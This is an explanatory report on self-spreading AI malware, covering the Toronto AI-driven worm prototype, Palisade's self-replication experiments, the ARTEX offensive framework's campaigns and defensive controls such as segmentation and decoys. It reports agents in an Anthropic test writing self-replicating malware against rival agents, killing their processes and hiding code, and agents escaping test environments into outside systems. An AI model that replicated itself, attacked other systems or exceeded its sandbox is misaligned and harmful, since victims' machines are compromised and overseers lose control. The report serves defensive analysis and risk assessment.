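# Self-Spreading AI Malware and How Governments and Companies Would Respond to It

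## What self-spreading AI malware is

Self-spreading AI malware is hostile software that relies on an artificial intelligence (AI) model to copy itself from one computer system to another. Researchers have built versions inside closed test networks, but as of mid-November 2026 no one had publicly confirmed a version sustaining itself on the open internet. The idea combines the computer worm and the AI agent, so its vocabulary comes from both computer security and machine learning.

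### Worms, viruses and attacks run by people

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (Halstead and Righetti, GovAI, 2026), defines a worm as malicious software that can move from one system to another by itself, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each one separately. In the best-known early case, Robert Morris Jr. released a program at MIT in 1988 that spread through the early internet (*A new AI powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff*, Fortune, 2026).

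Like a worm, a virus copies itself, but it sits inside another file or program and spreads when a person opens or shares that file. The distinction is blurry, because many early worms arrived as email attachments and spread only after somebody opened them. Halstead and Righetti still count those as worms.

A worm keeps spreading without anyone directing it, whereas an attack run by a person stops when that person does. The operator has to pick the victim, break in, look around and decide what to do next. In 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026).

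An attack can be almost fully automatic and still not be a worm. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group that it linked to the Chinese state. According to The Hacker News, a security news site, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at a few decision points. People still ran the attack. A worm also doesn't count as self-spreading AI malware merely because an AI model helped someone write it. Halstead and Righetti study worms of this kind, in which the AI's role ends before release and the worm cannot rework its own code afterwards. Once released, such a worm would behave much like WannaCry.

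### The terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. An exploit is the code that uses it, and writing one takes different skills from finding the flaw. A patch is a software update that removes the flaw, but it protects only the machines whose owners install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so it has no patch. Once the maker learns of it, it becomes an n-day, where n is the number of days since then. The payload is the part of the malware that does what the attacker ultimately wants, such as encrypting files for ransom.

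Malware does a great deal of its damage through old flaws. WannaCry exploited one for which a patch had been available for months. Guan and colleagues, whose experimental worm used no zero-days, say that most real attacks rely on known but unpatched flaws, misconfigurations and recurring kinds of weakness.

Halstead and Righetti call the most powerful exploits "elite exploits". An elite exploit requires no action by the victim, lets the attacker run code remotely with administrator rights or higher, and works on more than ten million systems. WannaCry and NotPetya, the other major worm of 2017, both used elite exploits. The US National Security Agency had developed them, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked them two months or less before the attacks.

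A large language model is stored as a file of numbers. Training produces these numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with 744 billion weights, takes up more than a terabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. Small models take up a few gigabytes. Running a model to get an answer is called inference. It usually requires a graphics processor (GPU) or a similar chip, although small models can run slowly on much less powerful hardware.

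An agent is a model inside a program that lets it repeatedly use tools, read the results and decide on its next step without a person approving each one. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot take it back, and a person who controls the machine it runs on can get around its safety training. A hosted model stays on a company's servers, and customers reach it through an application programming interface (API). The company handles every request and can refuse one or close an account.

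### Four forms

Two questions separate the forms of self-spreading AI malware: what copies itself, and where the model runs.

| Form | What copies itself | Where the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-borne worm | A piece of text | In the victims' own AI assistants |
| AI-driven worm on local weights | An attacking agent, sometimes with a model alongside | On captured machines that have enough computing power |
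| Weight-based replicator | The model weights and the software to run them | On the captured machines |
| API-based replicator | The agent's code, without a model | On an AI company's servers, through stolen or rented access |

A prompt-borne worm is text that makes an AI assistant act on it and pass it on to other assistants. Morris II, a research demonstration, spread between email assistants, and ClawWorm, from March 2026, spread between AI agents. The Hacker News distinguishes these worms, which attack the language model itself, from AI-driven worms, which use a language model to attack ordinary computers.

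In an AI-driven worm, the model examines each new machine and devises a way into it. Most of the current argument is based on a prototype that Guan and colleagues built at the University of Toronto and partner institutions. It ran on an open-weight model small enough for a single GPU. Many devices on a network cannot run even a small model, so the prototype lets agents on weak machines send their queries to a model on a stronger captured machine.

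The weight-based replicator is named for the model weights in its payload. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a report from Anthropic, describes a program that carries its weights along as it reproduces, or downloads them again from a public site, and then runs inference on the hardware it has taken over.

These last two forms can overlap, because "AI-driven" means that a model devises the attack and "weight-based" means that the model's weights spread with it. The Toronto prototype is both, since it sets up another copy of its model on any machine it captures that has a GPU. A program that copied its weights from device to device but got into every one with the same default password would be a weight-based replicator but hardly an AI-driven worm. A worm that kept its model on one captured server and sent out only lightweight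 agents would be AI-driven but not weight-based.

An API-based replicator copies only its code and relies on a commercial AI service for its reasoning, using credentials stolen from people, as TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* explains. The company that runs the service can cut the program off, at least until it finds another account. Underground shops already sell the kind of access a replicator would need. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled several cases in 2026 in which criminals ran up fraudulent bills of more than $100,000 a day on other people's AI and cloud accounts, and underground shops resold the access, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*. People, rather than AI programs, stole the access in those cases.

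### Two ways one could start

The most obvious source of self-spreading AI malware is a person who releases it. Halstead and Righetti write that from 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly launched ordinary worms that infected anywhere from thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security then made such attacks too difficult for most individuals, and states have carried out the recent major ones.

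The other possibility is that an agent begins to copy itself without being told to, either during some task or after escaping its developer's control. AI researchers call the underlying ability autonomous replication. RepliBench, a set of 86 test tasks built by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides this ability into four parts: obtaining resources such as money or computing time, getting a copy of the agent's own weights out of the developer's systems, installing itself on new machines, and persisting there for long periods. The five leading models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, though they succeeded at many of the components. Those models are long out of date, so the four-part breakdown is now more useful than the test result.

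There is some evidence that agents will write self-copying code without being asked. *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other*, a bulletin from Thailand's computer emergency response team (ThaiCERT), describes a test in which researchers put several agents on one virtual machine and told each to translate the same system from Python into a different programming language. None of the agents knew about the others. Within four hours, after noticing activity that conflicted with their own, they wrote self-replicating malware to attack one another. They also shut down processes that the rival models were using and tried to hide the malicious code. The test falls some way short of the feared case, in which an agent copies itself along with its model, because what replicated was code the agents had written. The setup also made a conflict almost certain.

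In practice, the two origins may overlap. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in cybersecurity tests where its model Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but actually had access. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped their testing environment and entered parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*. In each case, people had given the agents a task, and the agents' actions reached further than those people intended. A worm could start the same way, without anyone deciding to release it.

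An organisation whose machines are infected may see no difference on the first day based on where the malware came from. The origin matters more to investigators. If a person released the program, they have a suspect to find. If it began inside an AI company, that company probably holds the best records of what happened, but may have reasons to delay sharing them.

### How a response works, and who takes part

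Incident response has a fairly standard sequence: detect, analyse, contain, remove, recover, report.

Detection is noticing that something is wrong. Malware that carries a model has some distinctive signs, such as inference on a machine that has no reason to run a model, or files of several gigabytes arriving on one device after another. In the analysis stage, responders work out how the program got in, what it does and which traces would let others recognise it. These traces, such as a file's digital fingerprint or a network address, are called indicators of compromise. A worm that generates a new attack for every machine may well leave fewer traces in common across victims.

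Containment means stopping further spread, usually by disconnecting infected machines and closing the routes between parts of a network. Guan and colleagues tested their prototype on a network with no internal barriers, and they say even basic ones would have substantially limited its spread. Sometimes the operator of one service, called a control point, can also halt the spread with a single action, such as revoking an access key or taking down a software package.

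Removal means deleting the program, fixing the security flaw it used and changing any passwords and keys it could have copied. Recovery means returning to normal work, using backups if the malware destroyed data. Reporting means telling the authorities, customers and other organisations at risk. With a worm, reporting should not wait until the other steps are finished, because an organisation that hasn't been warned could reinfect machines that another has already cleaned.

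The parties involved have different information and powers. The victim can examine its own machines and usually little else. The software maker writes the patch. An AI developer that hosts the model the malware uses has the account records and can shut the account, but it has neither the records nor that control if it released the weights openly. The hosting provider rents out servers or stores the packages and model files that the malware draws on. A network operator carries the traffic and can quarantine an infected customer. Zhou and Freeman propose a quarantine method from the clean-up of Mirai, a network of hijacked household devices. The customer's browser can reach only a list of approved sites, and requests for any other site lead to clean-up instructions.

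Other parties exist mainly to connect these. A computer security incident response team (CSIRT) handles incidents for a country or a single organisation. Some, like Thailand's, use the older name CERT. An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) lets firms in one sector, such as banks or hospitals, exchange warnings about threats. The police investigate, seize equipment and, if there is a suspect, make arrests.

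### What exists outside the laboratory

A self-sustaining AI worm keeps finding new machines and keeps its model running without human help. No public report up to mid-November 2026 confirms one "in the wild", meaning on the machines of people who never agreed to run it. TecnoAndroid's *Worm AI, i test mostrano malware che si adattano come un polpo* describes AI worms as experiments, with no cases seen in the field. The Toronto prototype has never left its isolated network. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's tests did not show a small model replicating by itself across consumer devices.

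Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes the closest thing to self-spreading AI malware in criminal hands, a program called exploit_agent. Google's analysts found it on a server that its operator had left exposed. According to NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'*, the program compares software before and after a patch, infers what the patch fixed, drafts an exploit and runs it, with no person involved. The server also held data stolen from victims, though Google did not establish that the program's exploits had obtained it. The program automates attacks from its operator's server, but the published descriptions do not mention it copying itself onto the machines it breaks into, which it would have to do to be a worm.

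The lack of a confirmed case is only moderate evidence that there has been none. A slow, well-hidden worm could go unnoticed, and a victim who found one might mistake it for ordinary malware.

People who take the threat seriously disagree about what sort of threat it is. Guan and colleagues see a new kind of worm, because fixing one vulnerability does not stop a program that can look for another. Gary McGraw, who heads an AI security nonprofit, similarly told Fortune that the new worms look for "not just one bug, but any bug". John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat group, sees more continuity in current attacks. Khaama Press reports him as saying that attackers are not necessarily using new methods, but are exploiting known weaknesses faster and on a much larger scale. Halstead and Righetti focus on the ability to develop elite exploits, and argue that AI companies should test their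 models for it and consider safeguards if it appears. In effect, they treat the danger as a capability to restrict at its source. These positions are partly compatible, but they imply putting effort in different places, and the choice between them depends on factual questions. One is whether a self-spreading AI program could survive outside a laboratory, on machines that owners patch, monitor and switch off. Another is whether organisations would have to share information to contain it, or could each manage by protecting their own network. If they would have to share information, a further question is whether the current arrangements between governments and companies would get it to them in time.

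## The case that AI makes a new kind of worm

An ordinary worm's author chooses the flaws it will exploit and writes code for each one before releasing it. After that, the worm can only repeat the code. Some worms have carried several exploits, but owners who patched every flaw a worm used were safe from it. Guan and colleagues, who built the Toronto prototype, argue that an AI-driven worm has no fixed list of exploits, because it devises each attack as it goes and revises the ones that fail.

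They conclude that one patch can't stop the worm, and that each new infection costs the attacker nothing because the victims' machines do the computing. They also conclude that the company behind the model can't intervene, because the model runs on captured hardware and never connects to the company's servers.

The evidence for these points is uneven. The Toronto experiment tests the point about patches fairly directly. Researchers have tested the point about computing power only in pieces, and the point about the company follows almost automatically from choosing an open-weight model.

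### One patch is not enough

The Toronto team built a virtual network of 33 machines that resembled a company's. It included servers, workstations and small connected devices such as cameras, running many versions of Linux and Windows. The team planted at least one flaw on every machine. Some were specific flaws listed in public catalogues, including the one that WannaCry exploited. Others were general weaknesses, such as a default password or a web page that passes whatever a visitor types straight to a database. No ready-made exploit exists for these general weaknesses, because the details differ from one machine to the next.

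In each of 15 runs, the researchers started one copy of the worm on one machine and left it alone for seven days. The paper doesn't name the model, which dates from 2025, and the researchers did not retrain it.

In the average run, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines and started a new copy of itself on 20.4. The 23.1 machines are 70% of the 33 on the network. The paper gives 73.8%, which matches dividing by the 31.3 vulnerabilities instead. The worm reached about five generations (copies of copies) on average, and seven in two of the 15 runs.

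The researchers checked each machine directly instead of relying on the worm's logs, which could have been wrong because the worm had rewritten its own code several times after failed attempts. For the same reason, they kept the experiment's containment controls outside the virtual machines.

Individual attempts often failed. The worm identified the right flaw in 82% of them but gained administrator rights in only 44%. In two-thirds of the failed break-ins, it chose the right target and technique but wrote faulty code. Repetition made up for this, because a machine that resisted one copy would be attacked again by another. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, three tries would take 82% of machines. But about 30% of the machines had still not been taken after a week, so some must have been much harder for this model than others. It did worst on web applications, Windows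 and anything that required a password it hadn't yet found.

The best evidence for something new is the comparison between the two kinds of flaw. Averaged by machine, the worm broke in on 52% of attempts against named flaws and 55% of attempts against general weaknesses. An ordinary worm could have carried public exploits for the named flaws. It would have had much less to carry for the rest. Unfortunately, all 15 runs used the AI-driven worm, so they don't show how far a conventional worm with a large library of exploits would have got on the same network. (It is also true of any competent human intruder that one patch won't stop them, which is where practitioners begin their objections.)

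Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm gained administrator rights on these in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61%, which is higher than its overall rate. But the researchers had put public information about the flaws into a library that the worm could consult, including instructions for exploiting the two flaws in Linux. The worm succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts on those two, and in 13 of 27 on the third, a flaw in a programming tool called Marimo.

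So a worm can exploit flaws published after its model was trained, if something supplies it with fresh information. The test doesn't show that the worm could work out an exploit from the announcement of a flaw alone. Guan and colleagues think the ability to follow new instructions is serious in itself, because a worm that used a flaw within days of its publication could outpace most organisations' patching. Some human attackers are already that fast. The paper cites a security firm's finding that attackers were exploiting the Marimo flaw within ten hours of its disclosure.

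The small model's success is a little surprising, since earlier evaluations had mostly dismissed small open-weight models as too weak. Guan and colleagues think those evaluations confused the ability to decide what to do next with the knowledge needed to do it. They found that their small model decided reasonably well but lacked knowledge. The surrounding software, usually called a harness, made up for this by splitting the work into stages, keeping notes and supplying relevant information at each stage. If they are right, testing a model without a good harness can badly underestimate what someone else could do with it.

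The model kept making errors when it tried to install itself on new machines unaided, so the researchers added dedicated installation tools to the harness. With those tools, it started a working copy on 88% of the machines it had broken into. That figure partly reflects the researchers' engineering, although an attacker could do similar work.

In Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who commented on the manuscript but did not work on the study, called the research a "wake-up call". Unlike earlier worms, he said, "because this is AI powered, it can learn." This is true in a limited sense, because the worm recorded what it found and shared useful discoveries, such as passwords, between its copies. But its model's weights never changed, so the model did not get better at reasoning as the worm spread.

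### Free computing power

Suppose an attacker spends a fixed amount *F* preparing an attack and then *m* for each machine. Taking *n* machines costs

*F* + *m* × *n*.

For a team of experts who tailor each break-in, *m* is large because it includes days of skilled work, so they mostly go after valuable targets. For an ordinary worm, *m* is close to zero, but *n* can't exceed the number of machines with the flaws its author chose. Guan and colleagues argue that an AI-driven worm removes this trade-off because it tailors each attack at no extra cost to the attacker. A machine that no human intruder would bother with then becomes worth taking, they add, "if not for the data it holds, then as a launching pad".

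I'd be careful with the word "zero" here, one might say, but the paper is fairly clear about what it means.

Ordinary worms already spread at almost no extra cost, but an AI worm would also tailor its attack to each target at almost no extra cost. *F* isn't zero, since building the prototype took a team of researchers. The computing also takes time, even if the attacker never pays for it. Each target required hundreds of queries to the model, and the worm needed about five days to reach half of a small network. An attacker with a worm like this would be limited by the supply of captured processors rather than by money.

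The design shares those processors among the infected machines. An agent on a weak machine sends its observations to a captured machine that runs the model, and gets back a decision about what to do next. If that machine is overloaded or goes offline, the agent's queries go to another one. Disconnecting some of the infected machines would therefore leave the rest working, and they could reinfect cleaned machines.

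The 15 main runs did not test this part. The team had 30 graphics processors for all the runs, so it put them in a shared pool outside the test network, and every copy of the worm used the pool for its reasoning. Queries travelled back along the chain of infections to the first machine, which passed them to the pool. The design has no single point of failure, but in the experiment, unplugging that first machine would have cut off every copy from the pool.

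The team tested separately whether the worm could take over processors. It gave the worm administrator passwords for machines with real graphics processors, and in 68.8% of 32 attempts the worm got its own model running and launched a copy that used it. Copying the agent alone worked in 93.8% of attempts. Each part of the cycle has therefore worked, but no reported run combined breaking into a machine with a graphics processor, installing the model there, and using that model against the next target.

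The shared pool also makes the speed hard to interpret. Worms usually spread faster as they grow, because every new copy also looks for victims. This one spread at a roughly steady rate and then slowed down, possibly because new copies added no computing power. If so, a real worm that captured many processors might accelerate. But Guan and colleagues say a worm might spread more slowly than theirs did if the attacker started with only one machine able to run the model.

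Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research came closer to the full cycle in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, testing together the steps that RepliBench had tested separately. They told an agent to break into a web server, find the login details stored there and use them to install a language model on the server, along with the software that would let it act as an agent. A run succeeded if the newly installed model answered a query.

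The servers had four kinds of flaw between them. SQL injection lets an intruder send commands to a database, and server-side template injection does the same to the software that builds web pages. Broken access control means that a site fails to check what a visitor is allowed to see. A hash bypass lets an intruder get around a login check. The comparison between models comes only from the server with the hash bypass.

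| Agent | Model it installed | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
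| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Itself | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in the nine months between the release of Opus 4 in May 2025 and that of Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Hardly any of the gain came from better hacking, because Opus 4 already gained full control of the server in all 36 of its runs. It then usually failed to move the model across or get it working, tasks closer to system administration than to breaking in. The servers were too easy to break into to show whether the models had become better hackers. But the models did get better at moving and starting a large model, which a weight-based replicator has to do.

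Palisade also tested whether a copy could make another copy. With Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate was 9% at the second server and 6% at the third, again without refusals. Multiplying the rates for all three servers suggests that about one attempt in a thousand would reach the third. This estimate is rough because the researchers started each stage themselves from a working copy, and a real worm could keep retrying.

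In a separate demonstration, the researchers launched the smaller Qwen3.6-27B once, on a rented machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the next copy did the same to one in India. Each of the three machines had a different kind of flaw. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help, and then the researchers stopped it. They had set up each machine so that the next target could be reached at a known name, so the agent did not have to search for one. The paper reports only one such chain, so it gives no success rate.

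### Out of a provider's reach

Only the Qwen runs show a model replicating itself. Claude and GPT are hosted models, and in their runs they installed Qwen, an open-weight model, rather than copies of themselves. Once Claude Opus 4.6 had finished, the captured server was running Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, so any further spread would have depended on that model's 19% rather than Claude's 81%. Air and colleagues include the Claude and GPT results as an estimate of what open-weight models might manage when they catch up.

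Those runs, like the Toronto worm, needed no commercial AI service. Guan and colleagues conclude that a provider's safeguards, such as refusing requests or limiting how many a customer can make, are "structurally irrelevant" to stopping this kind of worm. That seems right for a worm that is already spreading on open weights. To make the point cleanly, the researchers barred the prototype from using any keys to commercial AI services that it might find on captured machines. A criminal would have no reason to impose that restriction, and if a worm used both kinds of model, providers would have some influence over the part that relied on theirs.

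The open-weight models had been trained to refuse such tasks too, and the training had some effect. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs at the first server, none of 114 at the second and 327 of 421 at the third. A worm cannot spread from a copy that refuses to attack, but refusals this erratic are a weak defence, even if nobody retrains the model to remove them.

Refusals also affect how the models compare. Air and colleagues say that Qwen3.6-27B matches GPT-5.4, at 33% each, but this excludes refusals. Counting every run, the figures are 27% and 15%, respectively. Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring ability, but a hosted model's refusal means a safeguard worked. The two models also used different harnesses, so the match is approximate at best.

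In some of the Palisade runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine it started on, although nobody had suggested this. The hosting platform could intervene against a worm that relied on such downloads, but not against one that carried its own weights.

### What the experiments left out

Both teams attacked targets they had deliberately made vulnerable. Every machine in the Toronto network had a way in, and Palisade's servers each had one easy flaw, with login details stored where a real web application would rarely keep them. Neither network had antivirus software, intrusion detection, or anyone to notice a strange process and shut the machine down.

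Guan and colleagues reply that they wanted to isolate the worm's reasoning, and that these limits apply to their prototype rather than to the kind of threat it represents. This is more convincing for some limits, such as faulty code, which should become less common as small models improve. But having a flaw on every machine is a property of the network, not the worm. In a company where one machine in fifty is vulnerable, the worm would use most of its queries on machines it can't enter, and each failed attempt would give somebody another chance to notice it. Neither experiment measured how a worm would perform under those conditions.

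Air and colleagues also concede that their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in, not the break-in itself, and that finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable processors is probably the biggest obstacle outside a laboratory. They add that they did not tune their harness or retrain any model for the task, so a determined attacker might achieve higher success rates.

Neither program hid its activity. The Toronto team deliberately left out concealment to limit the risk of misuse, and its worm produced recognisable traces, such as the use of the same stolen passwords on many machines. The researchers warn defenders not to rely on these traces, because an attacker could use the same AI reasoning to avoid detection.

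Hiding the model itself looks harder. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, and experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expected transfers of that size to stand out on a monitored network. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine at organisations that work with AI. They also point out that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while a typical organisation took ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by Mandiant. The comparison is somewhat unfair to defenders, because Mandiant's figure covers ordinary intrusions, many of which are hard to notice and few of which involve a server suddenly running a large model. But even detection within a day would allow many rounds of copying if targets were plentiful.

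Outsiders can't yet check all of the Toronto results. The preprint had not been peer-reviewed when it came out in June 2026, and the team withheld the name of the model, much of the harness and some experimental details. The team planned to let vetted researchers apply for access. The secrecy is reasonable given the subject, but it means the strongest evidence for a new kind of worm comes from one group's account of its own system.

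### Spread that nobody ordered

In both experiments, people told the program to spread. Air and colleagues distinguish the ability to replicate from the tendency to do so, and they measured only the ability. The tendency matters because an agent that has it might start a worm without anyone intending it.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) is the source of the test in ThaiCERT's bulletin, in which conflicting agents wrote self-replicating malware unprompted. It reports 120 episodes for each of several Claude models. All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. With Mythos 5, 98% of the episodes ended in a truce, while most with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

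Air and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which had seen no model spontaneously try to copy itself in its evaluations, even though the success rate on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. A hosted model would also first have to get its own weights out of its developer's systems, an obstacle the Qwen models did not face. Neither the Toronto nor the Palisade experiment tested whether a model could do this.

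## The case that it is a familiar threat moving faster

Government agencies that have dealt with AI-assisted attacks mostly describe old methods, used faster and against more targets. On 30 November 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert on what it calls agentic offensive frameworks, which use language models to automate parts of an attack for a human operator. According to MeriTalk, a US government technology news site, CISA had responded to numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators, though it did not say how many. CISA wrote that the frameworks "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" of attackers, or the vulnerabilities they target. The frameworks let attackers try more organisations and more ways into each one.

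Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reached much the same conclusion six days earlier, in its post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). It had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026), but "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel".

Neither agency was writing about worms, but the argument carries over because an AI-driven worm would probably need the same weaknesses, as the Toronto prototype did. Even a worm whose model reasons well can't exploit a weakness that isn't there. On this view, organisations already know how to stop such a worm, but many haven't taken the necessary steps.

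### ARTEX

The framework behind most of the alerts is ARTEX. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026 as a penetration-testing tool, which is software for finding weaknesses in systems the user has permission to attack.

The operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026), one model breaks the objective into smaller goals, "planner" agents choose the next step, and "worker" agents carry it out with existing security tools. The planners then use the results to choose the step after that. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained* (2026), the operator can follow all this on a dashboard and step in. ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to whichever one the operator selects. Cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were the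 most common on the attackers' servers that the FBI analysed.

Autumn-27 withdrew the code on 8 October, after reports of abuse. By then, other people were publishing their own versions, known as forks. The security company Infrawatch had found more than 130 variants by late November. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, claimed ownership of ARTEX that month and started selling a commercial edition, though Microsoft does not link the company to the attacks.

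In early November, another security company, Check Point, found 2,557 systems that had hosted an ARTEX dashboard, and anyone on the internet could still reach 1,608 of them. These figures are a poor guide to the number of attackers, because some of the dashboards may belong to legitimate testers and a careful criminal would keep theirs behind a firewall.

Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) summarizes an advisory the FBI issued on 13 November. The FBI found that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August, in sectors from banking to healthcare, and that some had gone from first targeting a victim to privileged access in under three hours. It also warned that the tool lets people with little skill run several complicated attacks at once. Microsoft named six groups that had adopted ARTEX, several of them working for the Chinese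 or North Korean state. Its *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) says these groups use the tool to "accelerate their existing workflows".

The largest reported campaigns had very different results. The table draws on iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) and, for ConnectWise, on Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*.

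| Attackers | Targets | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940, a China-aligned group | Customers of ConnectWise, an IT management company | Attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 organisations, with over 300 successes in one partial count |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least nine compromised |
| A Chinese-speaking attacker | Three South Korean banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |
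| A South Korean gang | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen, seven suspects arrested |

Microsoft reported only that the ConnectWise attackers tried to gain access to the 2,250 organisations, but some press accounts of the FBI advisory say they succeeded at all of them. In a partial count, the security firm Huntress saw sign-in activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000 organisations.

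In all of these campaigns, people chose the targets, set the objectives and paid for the models or stole access to them. ARTEX's agents work from the operator's server, and none of the published descriptions mention ARTEX installing itself on a victim's machine and continuing to work from there. It has spread only through people downloading it, like other open-source software.

One campaign came a little closer to sustaining itself. Amazon's cloud business caught ARTEX agents sending requests to decoy AI services in October and early November. According to *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*, the attackers in the most significant campaign Amazon found stole keys to AI models and used them to run the search for more keys. Stolen keys could remove the need to pay for a model, but the software still wasn't copying itself.

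### What each control would stop

Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) lists the five main protections CISA recommends. Each would interfere with a different step in a worm's spread.

| Control | Step it blocks | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer systems reachable from the internet | Finding a target | Services that have to be public |
| Patching | Breaking in through a known flaw | Zero-days, misconfigurations and leaked passwords |
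| Phishing-resistant multifactor authentication | Logging in with a person's stolen or guessed password | Keys that programs use to log in by themselves |
| Least privilege | Turning limited access into control of a machine or network | Flaws that give administrator rights directly |
| Segmentation | Reaching the next machine | Machines in the same segment, and trusted connections between segments |

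Multifactor authentication requires something besides a password. The phishing-resistant kind, such as a passkey, does not work on a fake login page. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access they need for their work. Segmentation puts barriers between parts of a network, so a compromised office laptop can't connect to the payroll server.

None of these defenses has to work every time. A worm dies out if each copy makes fewer than one new copy, on average, before somebody removes it. Suppose each copy can reach 50 machines and has a 10% chance of infecting each one. It will make five new copies on average, and the worm will spread quickly. If segmentation cuts the number of reachable machines to 15, and patching and better logins halve the chance of infection, the average falls to 15 × 0.05 = 0.75. The worm can still infect some machines, but each generation will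 tend to be smaller than the one before.

The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the worm meets similar defences everywhere. Retrying would also raise the worm's chance of success at each machine. Still, a worm has to break in repeatedly to spread, while a spy needs to get in only once. This is probably the best reason to expect ordinary defences to work against an unusual attacker.

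The NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026 found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and attacks on remote-access services. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* (2026) quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, blaming "years of technical debt" and a lack of basic protections for the gaps that AI has exposed.

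European agencies have added some advice aimed at automated attackers. Switzerland's cybersecurity centre recommends regular penetration tests. Ireland's suggests limits on creating accounts, tools that detect bots, and decoys. The frameworks send bursts of requests and try almost everything they find, so they are likely to touch a fake server or password that no employee would use. Microsoft has reported less attack traffic and accurate detection where defenders placed such decoys, according to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖* (2026). The British centre expects defenders to lose some of this advantage once somebody builds a framework designed for stealth.

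### How the controls did against ARTEX

The ConnectWise attack tested several of these controls at once. Storm-0940 automated password guessing against 327 accounts at eight organisations, making up to 2,900 attempts a minute. Even at that speed, all of the more than 151,000 attempts failed, and almost 98% of them were made on accounts that the systems had already locked.

The attackers did much better with credentials belonging to ConnectWise's own cloud applications. Customers had already given these applications access to their systems, and the applications signed in without a person, so multifactor authentication for employees made no difference. With four such credentials, the agents signed in to customers' systems more than 200 times in under four minutes. It is unclear whether patching would have helped. Microsoft says the attack did not exploit a vulnerability in its products, but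 how the credentials were stolen is uncertain.

Least privilege, which means giving each application only the permissions it needs, might have helped. Huntress saw one of the applications give itself the highest administrator role in a customer's system, which it could not have done with narrower permissions. The sign-ins also went through the customers in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which suggested to Huntress "a script working from a target list". If so, part of the attack's fastest stage may have needed very little AI.

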